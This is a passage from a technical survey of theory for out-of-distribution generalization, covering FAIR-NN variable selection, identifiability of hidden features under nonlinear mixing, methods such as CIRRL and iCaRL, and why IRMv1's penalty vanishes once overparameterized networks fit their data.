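Once the sample is large enough, FAIR-NN estimates m* as accurately, up to constant factors, as a network given S*. The rate depends on the component of m* that is hardest to estimate. Let α be that component's number of bounded derivatives divided by its number of inputs. With n examples per environment, the root-mean-square error shrinks at the rate n^(−α/(2α+1)), up to logarithmic factors.

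For example, suppose m* is a sum of functions with two bounded derivatives, and the hardest one to estimate has three inputs. Then α = 2/3 and the error shrinks like n^(−2/7), so ten times as much data roughly halves it. The relation between the label and the harmful variables can be far more complicated without slowing this rate. Until the sample is large enough to exclude the harmful variables, the error bound has an additional term proportional to γ. The required sample size grows as the differences between environments shrink, and Gu and colleagues do not give a number for it.

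The theorem describes the exact solution of the min-max problem, which can be intractable to find in the worst case because selecting invariant variables is NP-hard even for linear models. Gu and colleagues instead attach a random on-off gate to each variable, replace the gate with a smooth approximation that becomes sharper during training, and alternate gradient steps for g with gradient steps for the networks f_e. No theorem guarantees that this procedure finds the right variables. Gu and colleagues describe training as highly unstable and usually retrain an ordinary model on the selected variables afterwards.

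It nevertheless worked in their tests. In one simulation with two environments and 70 variables, a linear version had a squared coefficient error of about 0.01 with 1,000 examples per environment, while the error for ordinary least squares stayed near 1.5 at every sample size.

The neural version, FAIR-NN, was also tested on measurements from a light tunnel, a laboratory device with a known causal structure. The label was a reading from a light sensor placed behind two polarizers. The 11 candidate variables included its five direct causes, which were the intensities of three colours of light and the angles of the two polarizers. With 1,000 examples from each of two environments, FAIR-NN recovered all five causes. Its linear counterpart missed the angles, because the transmitted light varies with the squared cosine of the difference between them. After retraining on its selected variables,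 FAIR-NN predicted almost as well as a network given the true causes, even when strong interventions changed the other variables. For a network trained on all the variables, R², the share of variance explained, fell by about 0.2 when a misleading sensor among the other six variables was strongly disturbed.

Nonlinear invariant causal prediction selected no variables in this experiment. More data would not have helped, because the interventions in the second environment were only on variables that do not influence the label. The label's distribution was therefore the same in both environments, so the empty set was truly invariant.

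The largest limit is that FAIR-NN's representation can only keep or drop each input. It cannot combine several inputs into a new feature, as an image classifier must. Gu and colleagues state that if the representation may be any linear map to r features, at least r environments are necessary. They conjecture that for unrestricted nonlinear representations, no finite number may be enough.

A counting argument supports the conjecture for continuous inputs. A flexible Φ can divide the range of an environmental feature into many intervals and output only whether the value falls in a chosen group of them. Each training environment adds a fixed number of equations that this yes-or-no feature must satisfy, but the number of cut points is unlimited. Φ can therefore generally satisfy all the equations and still keep information about the label that will be misleading in a new environment.

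### Families of environments

Whether invariance in training extends to unseen environments also depends on how environments can vary. Kamath and colleagues studied this for inputs and labels that take finitely many values, and for all representations, not only those that select a subset of the variables. They describe each environment by a parameter θ, such as the rate at which colour disagrees with the label.

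Their Proposition 7 shows that a distribution that changes continuously with θ is not enough to guarantee that predictors invariant in the training environments are invariant in the rest. They construct a continuous family, with θ between 0 and 1, in which a learner that sees every environment with θ below ¼ still accepts predictors that are not invariant in the others. The family can start to change in a new direction after θ = ¼, and even infinitely many training environments before that point provide no information about that change.

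Proposition 8 assumes instead that every probability is an analytic function of θ, meaning that it equals a convergent power series near each point. For the full test, almost any two or more training environments then give exactly the predictors that are invariant across the whole family. This is because, for any representation, the expected label given its output is also analytic in θ, so it is either constant or takes any particular value only on a negligible set of θ. If it is not constant, two environments chosen at random will almost never give the same expected label. Finitely many inputs allow only finitely many essentially different representations, so the exceptions remain negligible in total.

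The result for the scalar test behind IRMv1 is much weaker. It requires training environments that fill a region of positive volume, and it guarantees only that the same predictors pass the scalar test everywhere. Some of these predictors use the colour, as the two-bit problem shows. For infinite input spaces, Kamath and colleagues also require a region of positive volume for the full test.

Digital images take finitely many values, so Proposition 8 formally covers them, but it helps little in practice. The number of possible representations is so large that many will be almost, but not exactly, invariant. Proposition 8 assumes exact knowledge of the distributions, and no realistic sample would be large enough to distinguish these representations from truly invariant ones. The proposition also gives no guarantee for environments outside the family, such as photographs from a new type of camera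 if only the backgrounds varied before.

### When the exact IRM problem minimizes OOD risk

Toyota and Fukumizu's theorem on the exact IRM problem also assumes measured variables, although IRM may transform them in any continuous way. The coordinates X₁ have a fixed relation to the label, and X₂ denotes the other coordinates. The possible environments are all the distributions that keep this relation. For squared loss, the predictor 𝔼[Y | X₁] has the lowest OOD risk, because X₂ can be useless or misleading in some environment. Toyota and Fukumizu proved that every continuous representation invariant across all these environments depends only on X₁.

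They also extended the theorem to classification with cross-entropy loss. This version requires at least two labels to be possible at every value of X₁, instead of requiring the label's distribution to vary continuously with X₁. The new requirement excludes invariant features that determine the label completely, which is the case where Ahuja and colleagues showed that IRM can keep environmental features.

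The most important condition in both versions is that invariance across the training environments implies invariance across all possible ones. Proposition 8 shows that this condition can hold when the inputs take finitely many values and there are two labels. Each probability in such an environment is the product of the probability of x₁, the fixed probability of the label given x₁, and the probability of x₂ given both. The environments in which every combination can occur therefore form an analytic family, and almost any two of them are enough to satisfy the condition. The theorem itself concerns continuous inputs, for which a conjecture by Gu and colleagues suggests that finitely many environments may never satisfy the condition. The theorem also assumes an exact solution of IRM's two-level problem, so it does not justify IRMv1.

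### Finding the variables and extrapolating the function

Even when the right variables are known, the training data provide information about the function m* only at the training inputs. Gu and colleagues show that if a model uses only the variables in S* and the new environment keeps the same m*, the model's worst-case squared error exceeds that of m* by the average squared difference between the model and m* on the new inputs. FAIR-NN controls this difference on the training inputs. If the new inputs lie elsewhere, the earlier off-support argument applies, and the model can make large errors even with the correct variables.

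Some extrapolation is possible if m* has a known structure. Dong and Ma (2022), in *First Steps Toward Understanding the Extrapolation of Nonlinear Models to Unseen Domains*, studied additive models, f(x) = f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂) + …, in which each function may be nonlinear and may act on one variable or a group of them. They let the joint distribution of the variables change a great deal, as long as the distribution of each variable or group on its own changes little. They proved that such a model extrapolates if the covariance of the features is well-conditioned, meaning that no feature is close to a linear combination of the others.

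For example, suppose two variables each take the values 0 and 1, and the training data contain the combinations (0, 0), (1, 0) and (0, 1) but never (1, 1). An additive function satisfies f(1, 1) = f(1, 0) + f(0, 1) − f(0, 0), so the training data determine the missing value. If the training data contain only (0, 0) and (1, 1), the variables are perfectly correlated, so the data don't determine how much each contributes or the value of f(1, 0). An unrestricted network also fails in the first case, because it can include a multiple of x₁·x₂, which is zero on all the training data but can take any value at (1, 1). Dong and Ma note that even two-layer networks have no guarantee outside the training support without further assumptions about the shift.

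*Statistical Learning under Heterogeneous Distribution Shift* (2023) gives a related result for a sum of two functions, one from a simple class and one from a complex class. If the relation between inputs and label stays fixed, the error on new data is less sensitive to changes in the joint distribution than to changes in the complex function's inputs. Both results require the new data to contain mostly familiar values of the individual variables, or of the complex function's inputs, in new combinations. Neither covers a variable outside its training range, such as the age of a patient older than any in the training data.

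## Guarantees when the relevant variables are hidden inside the input

For images, the learner observes only x = f(z_c, z_e) with a nonlinear f, so selecting among the inputs, as FAIR-NN does, no longer helps. The learner has to undo f, but the data do not determine how without further assumptions. Here z denotes all the hidden features and d their number.

### Why a nonlinear mixture hides its sources

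Hyvärinen and Pajunen showed in 1999 that independent features cannot in general be recovered from a nonlinear mixture of them. *Robustness of Nonlinear Representation Learning* (Buchholz and Schölkopf, 2024) gives a simple example. It starts with two independent standard normal features and rotates every point around the origin by an angle that grows with its distance from the origin. Because the standard normal distribution is symmetric around the origin, the rotated points have exactly the same distribution as the original ones. Their coordinates are again two independent standard normal features, but each is a nonlinear function of both original features. Either pair could have produced the observed inputs through some mixing function, so no amount of data is enough to identify the original pair.

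Extra environments help only if the hidden features must follow a restricted model. If the features may have any distribution in each environment, the twisted pair fits all the environments as well as the real pair does. Suppose instead that the features are normal in every environment and their mean moves to (2, 0) in a second one. The twist bends the shifted cloud of features into a curved shape, so the twisted features are not normal there. A learner that accepts only normal features in both environments can therefore reject every such twist except a rotation by a constant angle, which is a linear map.

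An observed auxiliary variable, such as an environment label, can identify the hidden features if they are independent given that variable and it changes their distributions enough (*Concept Modulation Models*, 2026). According to *DSReg* (2026), identifiability has always come from one of three sources outside the training objective: an auxiliary variable, a model of the hidden features, or a restriction on the mixing function.

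### What supervised risk says about a representation

Low risk is not evidence that a network has undone f. Two pairs (Φ, w) and (Φ′, w′) are equivalent if w(Φ(X)) = w′(Φ′(X)) with probability 1. *A Fiber Criterion for Representation Identifiability in Supervised Learning* (Sevetlidis, 2026) shows that the predictor determines a property of Φ if and only if all equivalent pairs in the allowed model class share that property. Risk depends only on the predictor, so it determines no more about Φ than the predictor does.

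Suppose that Φ outputs only the shape of the animal. If we add the background as a second output and the last layer ignores it, every prediction and every risk stays the same, even though the representation now contains z_e. We therefore cannot use any risk value to establish that a representation is free of environmental features. The full invariance test, however, rejects the enlarged representation whenever the background would improve predictions in some training environment.

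Theorem 3.3, which contains this criterion, follows almost directly from the definitions, but it is useful because it shows where other evidence is needed. One can restrict the model class, for example to last layers that map different feature values to different outputs. A representation then ignores a transformation of the input exactly when the predictions do. One can also rely on a known bias of the training procedure toward some equivalent pairs over others, or collect more observations, such as data from several environments.

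An ignored output does no harm in a new environment, because the two predictors agree on every input. Pairs of predictors that agree on the training distribution but differ elsewhere are more dangerous, and Sevetlidis's definition also treats them as equivalent.

Sevetlidis also trained image networks on Waterbirds, a collection of bird photographs in which the background is a misleading clue, and matched the methods on overall performance, with test accuracies between 87.7% and 89.0%. A simple classifier could predict the background with 88.7% accuracy from ERM's representation and 82.1% accuracy from that of a network with a narrow bottleneck. Accuracy on the worst combination of bird and background was 59.0% for ERM and 55.2% for the bottleneck network. The standard deviations across ten runs were 8 to 12 points, so it is uncertain which of the two did better, but removing some of the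 background information brought no visible gain in robustness.

### Recovering the features up to a linear map

Most positive results use the same two steps. The learner first finds a representation with

Φ(x) = Hz + c,

where H is an unknown invertible matrix and c is a constant. It has then turned the nonlinear problem into a linear one, with Φ(x) as the input and H as the mixing matrix, and it can apply a linear method. *Identifying Linearly-Mixed Causal Representations from Multi-Node Interventions* (2023) defends linear mixing assumptions on this ground, as one module in a longer pipeline.

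Buchholz, Rajendran and colleagues (2023), in *Learning Linear Causal Representations from Interventions under General Nonlinear Mixing*, proved that the first step is possible for almost any smooth mixing function that loses no information. They assume that each hidden feature is a weighted sum of the features that cause it plus normally distributed noise. They also require one reference environment and, for every hidden feature, at least one environment that changes only that feature's equation. The change may affect the feature's weights, noise variance or mean, and the learner need not know which feature it affects. Any two models of this kind that generate the same data then have hidden features related by an invertible linear map. If each change also removes the feature's dependence on its causes, the features are determined individually, up to order and scale.

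The proof subtracts the log-density of x in the reference environment from its log-density in another environment. The effect of f on the density is the same in every environment, so it cancels. The difference is a quadratic function of z because both hidden distributions are normal. An intervention on a single feature changes only that feature's equation, so the quadratic part has rank at most 2. Buchholz and colleagues work through the causal graph from its sources and show that only a linear change of coordinates preserves this structure in every environment.

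They also show that most of the assumptions are needed. With d − 2 interventions, recovery up to a linear map can fail. It can also fail if the noise may have any distribution, or if interventions set features to fixed values.

The requirement that environments change every hidden feature fits poorly with invariance-based learning. In the latent Gaussian model behind Theorem 5.1, the invariant features have the same distribution in every environment and the environmental ones all change at once, so one cannot simply apply one theorem after the other. Buchholz and colleagues also have no label in their model, so they give no bound on risk.

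Their experiments supported the theory on simple data. They trained a network, whose last layer had the form of the quadratic formula, to distinguish reference examples from intervened ones. With five hidden features and a random neural network as the mixing function, a linear function of the learned features explained 96% to 98% of the variance of the true features. The figure was 57% to 68% for a standard variational autoencoder, a network that learns to compress and reconstruct its input. On drawn images of 2, 5 and 10 balls, where the hidden features were the balls' coordinates, the method explained 84%, 91% and 83% of the variance, and the autoencoder explained at most 36%.

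*What Makes a Representation Good for Single-Cell Perturbation Prediction?* (2026) is another example of the same kind. It assumes a smooth, invertible mixing function and recovers the hidden features up to a linear map and a constant, using data from a reference environment and 2d_e other environments that vary enough.

Invariant prediction only requires separating z_c from z_e as a block, because a nonlinear classifier can work with any invertible function of z_c. *Should Bias be Eliminated?* (2025) proves a result of this kind for smooth invertible mixing when the density of the hidden features, given the label and environment, has a separate factor for each feature. If d_e + 1 environments vary the environmental features in sufficiently different ways, the learned coordinates whose distribution never varies contain the invariant block. The linear theorem for IRM requires the same number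 of environments. The result doesn't refute the conjecture by Gu and colleagues that no finite number is enough for unrestricted representations, because the learner here must reproduce the whole distribution of x with an invertible model, whereas their conjecture concerns invariance of the label alone.

### Predicting the effect of new interventions

Saengkyongam, Rosenfeld and colleagues (2023), in *Identifying Representations for Intervention Extrapolation*, treat the environment as a set of numerical settings a that the learner observes, such as the doses of several drugs. Their model is

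z = M·a + V, x = f(z), Y = ℓ(z) + U,

where M is an unknown matrix, ℓ is an unknown nonlinear function, and the noise terms V and U are independent of a but may depend on each other. The task is to predict the average label under settings outside the training range.

The settings a affect the hidden features z linearly, so the average of z is a linear function of a. Saengkyongam and colleagues require the same of the learned representation and call this linear invariance. Suppose there is one hidden feature z = a + V, where V has mean zero, variance σ² and a symmetric distribution. A representation that outputs z³ then has the average a³ + 3σ²a, which is not linear in a, so the requirement rules out that representation. A constant representation would meet the requirement, so the representation must also be one-to-one on the set of inputs that f can produce.

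By Theorem 6 of the paper, these two conditions hold exactly when Φ(x) = Hz + c. The theorem assumes that f and Φ are differentiable with bounded slopes, that V has a sufficiently regular density, such as a normal one, and that the training settings fill some open region. Because the density is regular, the linear relation extends from that region to all settings. The slope of any nonlinear part of Φ would then have to average to a constant under every shift of V, and for such a density only a constant slope does.

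In the second step, the learner predicts the label. It first regresses Φ(x) on a, which gives the matrix HM and a residual that is linear in V. It then fits the label as the sum of a function of Φ(x) and a function of the residual. The function of the residual accounts for the hidden dependence between V and U, so the function of Φ(x) represents ℓ up to a constant, which the average label determines. To predict under a new setting of a, the learner uses HM to shift the residuals and averages the function of Φ(x) over the shifted values.

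This avoids the impossibility results of Christiansen and colleagues for two reasons. The settings act on z linearly, so their effect outside the training range is known. V can also take every value, so every value of z already occurs in training and new settings only change how often each occurs. However, the environments must form a continuum that fills an open region, which ten separate environments cannot do, however different they are. There must also be at least as many settings as hidden features, and the predictions require the new settings as an input, which a classifier that receives an unlabelled photograph does not have.

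The method is an autoencoder with an added penalty for violating linear invariance. In simulations with 10-dimensional inputs, Saengkyongam and colleagues trained it on settings between −1 and 1 and tested it on settings between −3 and −1. With 2, 4 and 10 hidden features, its errors were close to those of a version given the true z and far below those of a network predicting the label from the settings alone.

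### Invariant Causal Representation Learning

Lu and colleagues proposed invariant Causal Representation Learning (iCaRL), which targets the OOD risk directly. It recovers each hidden feature separately, up to a nonlinear change of scale, rather than a linear mixture of the features. The label's distribution given its hidden causes must be the same in every environment, and nothing unobserved may influence both the label and the hidden features. Given the label and environment, the features must have an exponential-family density, a broad class that includes normal densities. A neural network inside this density can represent dependence between the features.

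The algorithm has three phases.

1. Train a variational autoencoder whose model of the hidden features depends on the label and environment, and use it to infer the features of each training example.
2. Find the causes of the label among these features. Two independent causes become dependent once the label is known, so the method selects pairs whose dependence increases when it conditions on the label.
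3. Train a classifier on the causes alone. For an input from a new environment, search for the hidden features that best reproduce it, and pass the causes among them to the classifier.

Lu and colleagues proved that, with unlimited data, phase 1 recovers the features and the final predictor generalizes optimally out of distribution. The number of environments needed depends on the features' density. Each feature needs at least two statistics to describe its distribution, and the number of distinct pairs of label and environment must exceed the total number of statistics. With ten hidden features and two classes, this requires at least 21 pairs, and so at least 11 environments. The proof also requires every value of the causes to be possible in training, which is again the overlapping-supports condition.

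The second phase can fail under the stated assumptions, which allow the causes to influence each other. Suppose two causes have variance 1 and correlation 0.5, and the label is their sum plus noise of variance 1.5. The causes' covariance given the label is 0.5 − 1.5²/4.5 = 0. Conditioning on the label removes their dependence instead of increasing it, so the test misses both causes. The guarantee therefore needs an extra assumption, for instance that the causes are independent within each environment.

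The simplest experiment gives weaker support than the published comparison suggests. One hidden feature equalled the label, and another was the label plus noise with scale 0.2 and 2 in training and 100 at test. With a nonlinear mixing function, the mean squared test error was 221 for ERM, 150 for IRM and 28 for iCaRL. But the label had variance 1, so always predicting 0 would have given an error of about 1. When the learner observed the two features directly, ERM and IRM had no test error, while iCaRL's was 1.00, about the same as always predicting 0. Replacing iCaRL's autoencoder with an ordinary one raised its error from 28 to 1,175, so identification did matter to the method.

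### A bound on the worst-case risk

Sola, Bühlmann and Shen (2025), in *Causality-Inspired Robustness for Nonlinear Models via Representation Learning*, do not try to remove all environmental features. They bound how much a new environment may differ from the training ones and minimize the worst-case risk within that bound. In their latent model, the hidden features and the label together satisfy linear equations,

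(z, Y) = B·(z, Y) + ε + δ^e,

where B is a fixed matrix, ε is noise, and δ^e is a random shift that differs between environments. One reference environment has no shift.

The method, called CIRRL, has two stages. An autoencoder first learns a representation from which it can reproduce the distribution of x, while another network pushes the representation towards a normal distribution within each environment. A linear regression then predicts the label from the representation, after centring both on their averages in the reference environment. Its coefficients b minimize

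R⁰(b) + γ Σ_e ω_e [R^e(b) − R⁰(b)],

where R⁰ is the squared error in the reference environment and the weights ω_e sum to 1. With γ = 0 this is ordinary regression on the reference data, and with γ = 1 it is regression on the pooled data. Larger values penalize any increase in risk outside the reference environment more heavily.

If the first stage has recovered z up to a linear map and a constant, the objective equals the largest squared error over a definite set of environments. These are the ones whose shift v satisfies

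𝔼[v vᵀ] ≤ γ Σ_e ω_e 𝔼[δ^e δ^eᵀ],

so shifts can be up to √γ times as large as the typical training shift, in the directions in which the training environments varied. If the noise and shifts are also elliptical, as normal distributions are, and the average shift affects the label only through z, no other function of x has a lower worst-case risk.

For example, suppose z_c has variance 1, the label is z_c plus noise of variance 1, and z_e is the label plus further noise of variance 1. Only z_e shifts between environments, and the shift has variance 0 in the reference environment and 2 in one other environment of equal weight. The best predictor gives z_e a weight of 1/(2 + γ) and z_c the rest. The weight on z_e is 0.33 with γ = 1, which is ERM, and 0.08 with γ = 10. If the shift's variance rises to 10 in a new environment, the squared error is 1.67 with γ = 1 and 0.92 with γ = 10, while a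 predictor that uses only z_c has an error of 1. Each predictor is guaranteed to have a lower error than the one that uses only z_c while the shift stays within the bound set by its γ. Beyond that bound the guarantee no longer holds, and the predictor that uses only z_c is better if the shift is large enough.

The first stage carries most of the risk. Sola and colleagues take its guarantee from a theorem that assumes the hidden features follow a mixture of normal distributions and the mixing function is piecewise linear. Their simulation used a polynomial mixing function, which the theorem does not cover, but CIRRL still had lower errors than ERM, and ERM had lower errors than IRM. They also predicted the activity of one gene from that of nine others, using 11,485 unperturbed cells and ten environments with 100 to 500 cells each. CIRRL generally had lower errors than both methods in environments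 where researchers had perturbed other genes, and its performance levelled off for γ above 10.

The theorems trade assumptions about f, the hidden features and the environments against one another.

| Result | Mixing function f | Hidden features | Environments | Guarantee |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Buchholz and colleagues | smooth, loses no information | linear causal model, normal noise | a reference, and an intervention on each feature separately | z up to a linear map; no label |
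| *Should Bias be Eliminated?* | smooth, invertible | separate density factor for each feature | d_e + 1, varied enough | z_c as a block |
| Saengkyongam and colleagues | one-to-one, bounded slope | linear effect of settings plus noise that takes all values | continuous range of known settings | z up to a linear map; average label under new settings |
| Lu and colleagues | one-to-one, smooth, plus noise | exponential family given label and environment | more label–environment pairs than statistics | each feature up to rescaling; optimal OOD generalization |
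| Sola and colleagues | linear pieces (or another identifiable class) | linear causal model with additive shifts | a reference and shifted environments | lowest worst-case risk for shifts of bounded size |

### Why the counterexample does not apply

These theorems don't conflict with the construction by Rosenfeld and colleagues, in which the representation drops z_e inside balls around the training means and uses it elsewhere, because they restrict the model everywhere, not only where there are training data. In the setting of Saengkyongam and colleagues, Φ must be one-to-one on every possible input, but the construction maps inputs with different backgrounds to the same output throughout each ball. An autoencoder with this representation would fail to reconstruct the backgrounds of nearly all the training examples, which would reveal the violation.

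A subtler version could keep all the information and be linear in z inside the balls but nonlinear outside them. The models of the hidden features exclude this too. A normal density is positive everywhere, so making the representation nonlinear in any region makes its output distribution non-normal. If Φ is linear in z everywhere, adding a linear last layer gives a single linear function of z, which cannot match the optimal invariant predictor near the training data and ERM far away.

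This protection requires the conditions to hold exactly. With many environmental features, almost no training examples fall outside the balls, so a bend there would change the distribution too little to detect in any realistic sample. Identifiability would then give no protection in practice, unless the network's architecture or training also kept it from bending.

### When the assumptions hold only roughly

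Buchholz and Schölkopf show that some identifiability theorems guarantee nothing once their assumptions are violated, however slightly. This happens if a class of mixing functions is identifiable, the larger class of all continuous one-to-one functions is not, and functions in the smaller class can approximate every function in the larger one. Polynomials and piecewise linear functions meet these conditions for suitable hidden distributions. For example, the twisting rotation is not piecewise linear, but a piecewise linear function with enough small pieces approximates it as closely as desired. Data from that function look almost the same as unmixed data, although the theorem implies that the two can be distinguished. CIRRL relies on a theorem with this weakness.

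They tested this by generating data from two normal features with such a piecewise linear twist and starting a variational autoencoder at the true solution. Training moved it away from that solution to a simple rotation of the data. The difference in the data was too small to outweigh the network's bias toward simple functions.

Local isometries behave better. These are mixing functions that preserve small distances, so that a small change in z moves x by the same amount wherever it happens. A local isometry between spaces of equal dimension can only be a rotation or reflection plus a constant. Results from the theory of elastic materials show that this rigidity survives small violations. Buchholz and Schölkopf measure the violation by a quantity Θ, which sums over all values of z how far the derivatives of f and its inverse are from those of a rotation. They then choose, among all models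 that generate the observed data, the one closest to a local isometry. Its features equal

Az + b + h(z),

where A is a rotation, b is a constant and the average size of h is at most a constant times Θ. If the hidden features are also independent and not normal, a second step recovers them individually. Their average correlation with the true features, where 1 is perfect, is then at least 1 − CΘ² for some constant C. Halving the violation cuts the possible loss to a quarter.

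These bounds are a first step, since their constants have no stated numerical values, finding the closest local isometry is a hard non-convex problem, and the theorem assumes that the distribution of x is known exactly. The main result also requires the hidden features to have bounded support and a density that stays above zero on it, which rules out the normal distributions used in most of the theorems above. Buchholz and Schölkopf note that algorithms that uncover the true hidden structure of complex data beyond toy settings are still lacking.

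A small remainder h in training does not by itself guarantee OOD generalization. If the last layer has weights w, the remainder changes the prediction by w·h(z). In a new environment where no value of z is more than K times as likely as in training, the mean squared change is at most K times its training value. The bound does not constrain h at values of z that never occurred in training.

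## What training adds: which solution a network reaches

Rosenfeld and colleagues proved that a predictor whose invariance penalty is nearly zero can still fail in a new environment, but they did not prove that gradient descent finds such a predictor. Whether it does depends on the starting weights, which features grow fastest, and what signal remains once the network fits its training data. So far, theory addresses these questions only for small or idealized networks.

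### How fitting the data silences the penalty

Once an overparameterized network fits its training data, IRMv1 has almost nothing left to measure. Take logistic loss and an example with label y = ±1. Its margin is m = y·Φ(x), which is positive if the network classifies it correctly, and its loss is log(1 + e^(−m)). Multiplying the output by w changes this loss at the rate

−m/(1 + e^m), at w = 1.

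The size of this gradient is 0.27 at a margin of 1, 0.03 at a margin of 5 and 0.0005 at a margin of 10. IRMv1 averages the gradient over an environment and squares it, so if every margin is 10 the penalty is about 2 × 10⁻⁷. The penalty is the same whether the network reached those margins through the shape of the cow, the grass, or memorized details of individual photographs.

In Colored MNIST the penalty works only because some labels are wrong. A predictor that outputs ±1.1 according to shape is right on 75% of the examples, and each of these contributes a gradient of −0.27. Each of the other 25% contributes +0.82, so the average is zero. The zero-average condition therefore compares the network's confidence with its error rate. If the network memorizes the flipped labels, it makes no training errors and the comparison is uninformative.

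Raising the penalty strength λ does not restore the signal. With λ = 10,000 and all margins at 10, the weighted penalty is 0.002, and the network can cut it by a factor of 10,000 by scaling its outputs up by 50%, without changing any feature. Wald, Yona and colleagues (2022), in *Malign Overfitting*, proved a precise version of this for linear models on linearly separable data. They showed that as a small weight decay added to IRMv1 shrinks to zero, the direction of the optimal weights approaches that of a maximum-margin classifier on the pooled data, the kind of classifier that ordinary training with logistic loss also tends towards. Their result covers the minimizers but not the path of gradient descent, because the penalty is not convex and the usual methods for tracking that path do not apply.

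Other invariance conditions fail in the same way when a network fits its training set exactly. All the training risks are zero, so their variance is zero. The expected label given the output is the same in every environment, so the network passes even the full invariance test. With squared loss, the output equals the label, which satisfies Huh and Baidya's condition on the average output for each label. *Robust Invariant Representation Learning by Distribution Extrapolation* extrapolates the IRMv1 penalty beyond the training environments, which in effect makes them more diverse, and reports gains in overparameterized settings. But if the extrapolated penalty is still built from gradients on the training examples, a network that fits all of them with large margins will make this penalty nearly zero too.

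### Malign overfitting

Even when a penalty provides no signal, networks might find invariant solutions for some other reason. In ordinary prediction, models that fit noisy training data perfectly often generalize well, which researchers call benign overfitting. Wald and colleagues proved that in some simple settings benign overfitting cannot extend to invariance.

Their model has two classes, y = ±1, and d input coordinates:

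x ~ N(y·μ_c + y·θ·μ_s, σ² I).

The vector μ_c is the direction of the invariant feature, and the perpendicular vector μ_s is the direction of the environmental feature. Only θ, which lies between −1 and 1, differs between environments, and it sets how strongly the environmental feature follows the label. The training set has N₁ examples with θ = 1 and N₂ examples with another value θ₂, and each input has more coordinates than there are training examples. The robust error is the largest error rate over all θ between −1 and 1.

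Theorem 1 applies to any N₁ and N₂ above 65, any target error, and any required margin up to a limit of order 1/√N, where N = N₁ + N₂. For each choice, there are signal strengths, a noise level and a dimension at which three statements hold, each with probability at least 99%.

- A two-stage algorithm finds a linear classifier with robust error below the target.
- A simple average of the examples, each multiplied by its label, separates the training data with a margin above the limit.
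- Every learning rule whose classifier separates the training data with the required margin has a robust error of at least one half.

The last statement applies to rules that know which environment each example came from, whatever penalty they use. It holds even though an invariant classifier, the vector μ_c, fits all the data. Many other classifiers have similar or larger margins, and no algorithm can use the sample to distinguish μ_c from them.

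This happens because noise makes up most of each high-dimensional example, so different examples are almost perpendicular. The classifier is a weighted sum of the examples, each multiplied by its label, plus a component that is almost unrelated to μ_c and μ_s. How well the classifier fits one example then depends mainly on that example's own weight, so fitting all of them requires almost all the weights to be positive. If θ₂ = 0, each example from the first environment adds a little of μ_s to the sum and examples from the second add none, so nothing cancels the environmental direction. To remove it, the classifier would have to give the first environment a total weight of zero, and would then fail to fit it.

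The proposed fix does not try to fit the training data. In the first stage, the algorithm uses half of each environment's examples to compute a separate classifier for that environment, equal to the average of label times input. In the second stage, it uses the other half to choose coefficients v₁ and v₂ for combining the two classifiers, requiring the average output for positive examples to be the same in both environments. If θ₂ = 0.5, the two classifiers are roughly μ_c + μ_s and μ_c + 0.5μ_s, and the condition leads to v₁ = −0.5 and v₂ = 1. This cancels the environmental parts and leaves half of μ_c. The invariance condition remains effective because the second stage fits only two numbers, on data that the first stage did not use.

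Simulations with N₁ = 800 and N₂ = 100 agreed with the theory. In low dimensions, IRMv1 and four other invariance methods had clearly lower robust error than ERM. As the dimension grew, all five reached 100% training accuracy and their robust accuracy approached ERM's, with IRMv1's almost identical to it. Only the two-stage method stayed robust. Wald and colleagues also trained linear classifiers on random features from a frozen image network on Waterbirds, with a penalty on the difference in missed detections between water and land backgrounds. The penalty stopped working once the classifier had about 1,000 features, roughly when it could fit the training data. The two-stage version reduced the difference by an average of 20% regardless of the number of features.

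The theorem is narrower than the paper's subtitle, *Interpolation Can Provably Preclude Invariance*, may suggest. It requires the environmental signal to be stronger than the invariant one unless one environment is tiny. With the published constants, the two signals can have similar strength for every θ₂ only if the first environment has more than 4,600 times as many examples as the second. With equal sizes, the theorem requires θ₂ to be above about −0.01, so it doesn't cover a second environment in which the environmental feature clearly reverses. It also covers only linear classifiers. Wald and colleagues expect it to extend to nonlinear ones but leave that to future work. The result that the penalty vanishes already applies to nonlinear networks, because the calculation above uses only the network's outputs.

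### Which features grow during training

Before a network fits everything, it learns some features faster than others. Chen, Huang and colleagues studied this process in *Understanding and Improving Feature Learning for Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (2023), using a two-layer convolutional network trained on a version of the two-bit problem of Kamath and colleagues. One patch of each input contains both bits, where each bit sets the sign of its own direction, and the other patch contains only noise.

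Under ERM, the network learns both features. If the environmental feature disagrees with the label less often than the invariant feature does, on average over the training environments, its weight increases more at every step. The invariant feature's weight still grows, so a network that fails in a new environment may still contain the feature it needs to succeed there. The main theorem uses a linear activation, which makes the network a linear function of its input. The paper treats nonlinear activations in an appendix.

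Two results from 2026 suggest that learning the environmental feature early can do more harm in nonlinear networks. *Mitigating Spurious Correlations with Memorization-Guided Dataset De-Biasing* (2026) studies very wide networks in the neural tangent kernel regime, where training behaves like regression with a fixed kernel. These networks learn the environmental feature faster early on if its strength, discounted for how often it misleads, exceeds that of the invariant feature. *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model* (2026) studies a two-layer ReLU network. The invariant signal is harder to learn in this model because it is the exclusive-or of two bits, neither of which predicts the label alone, while the environmental feature predicts it linearly. Stochastic gradient descent (SGD) learns both, but the environmental feature eventually suppresses the signal.

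IRMv1 changes this picture in an unwelcome way. Chen and colleagues proved that with a strong enough penalty and small random initial weights, training drives the penalty to zero and the network learns neither feature, however many environments there are. A one-parameter version shows why. Let the output be c times the shape in Colored MNIST. The IRMv1 gradient is then

c·(1/(1 + e^(−c)) − 0.75),

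which is zero at c = 0 and at the correct value c = 1.10. Its square rises to 0.004 between the two. With λ = 1,000 the penalty therefore reaches about 4 on the way, while the risk falls by only 0.13 over the whole distance. Gradient descent that starts near zero stops at c ≈ 0.002. In this example the trap exists whenever λ is above about 16, and a run that starts beyond the peak, at c = 0.6 for instance, reaches the correct value.

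This explains why IRMv1 depends on ERM pretraining. Chen and colleagues proved that if ERM has learned both features and converged, the next IRMv1 step strengthens the invariant feature and weakens the environmental one. But if ERM has barely learned the invariant feature, the next step weakens it further. Both results are for a single step and a linear activation.

Their remedy is to learn more features before applying the penalty. Feature augmented training (FeAT) repeatedly splits the training set into examples the current network classifies correctly and examples it gets wrong. It then trains on the second group to find new features, while keeping the loss low on the first. On the original Colored MNIST, IRMv1 reached 60% test accuracy on frozen ERM features and 71% on frozen FeAT features; the best achievable was 72%. On the version with a stronger shape signal, it reached 74% and 82%,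 respectively, against a best of 87%. FeAT has to stop at the right time. On the original problem, the network's own test accuracy was 11% after one round, 71% after two and 10% after three.

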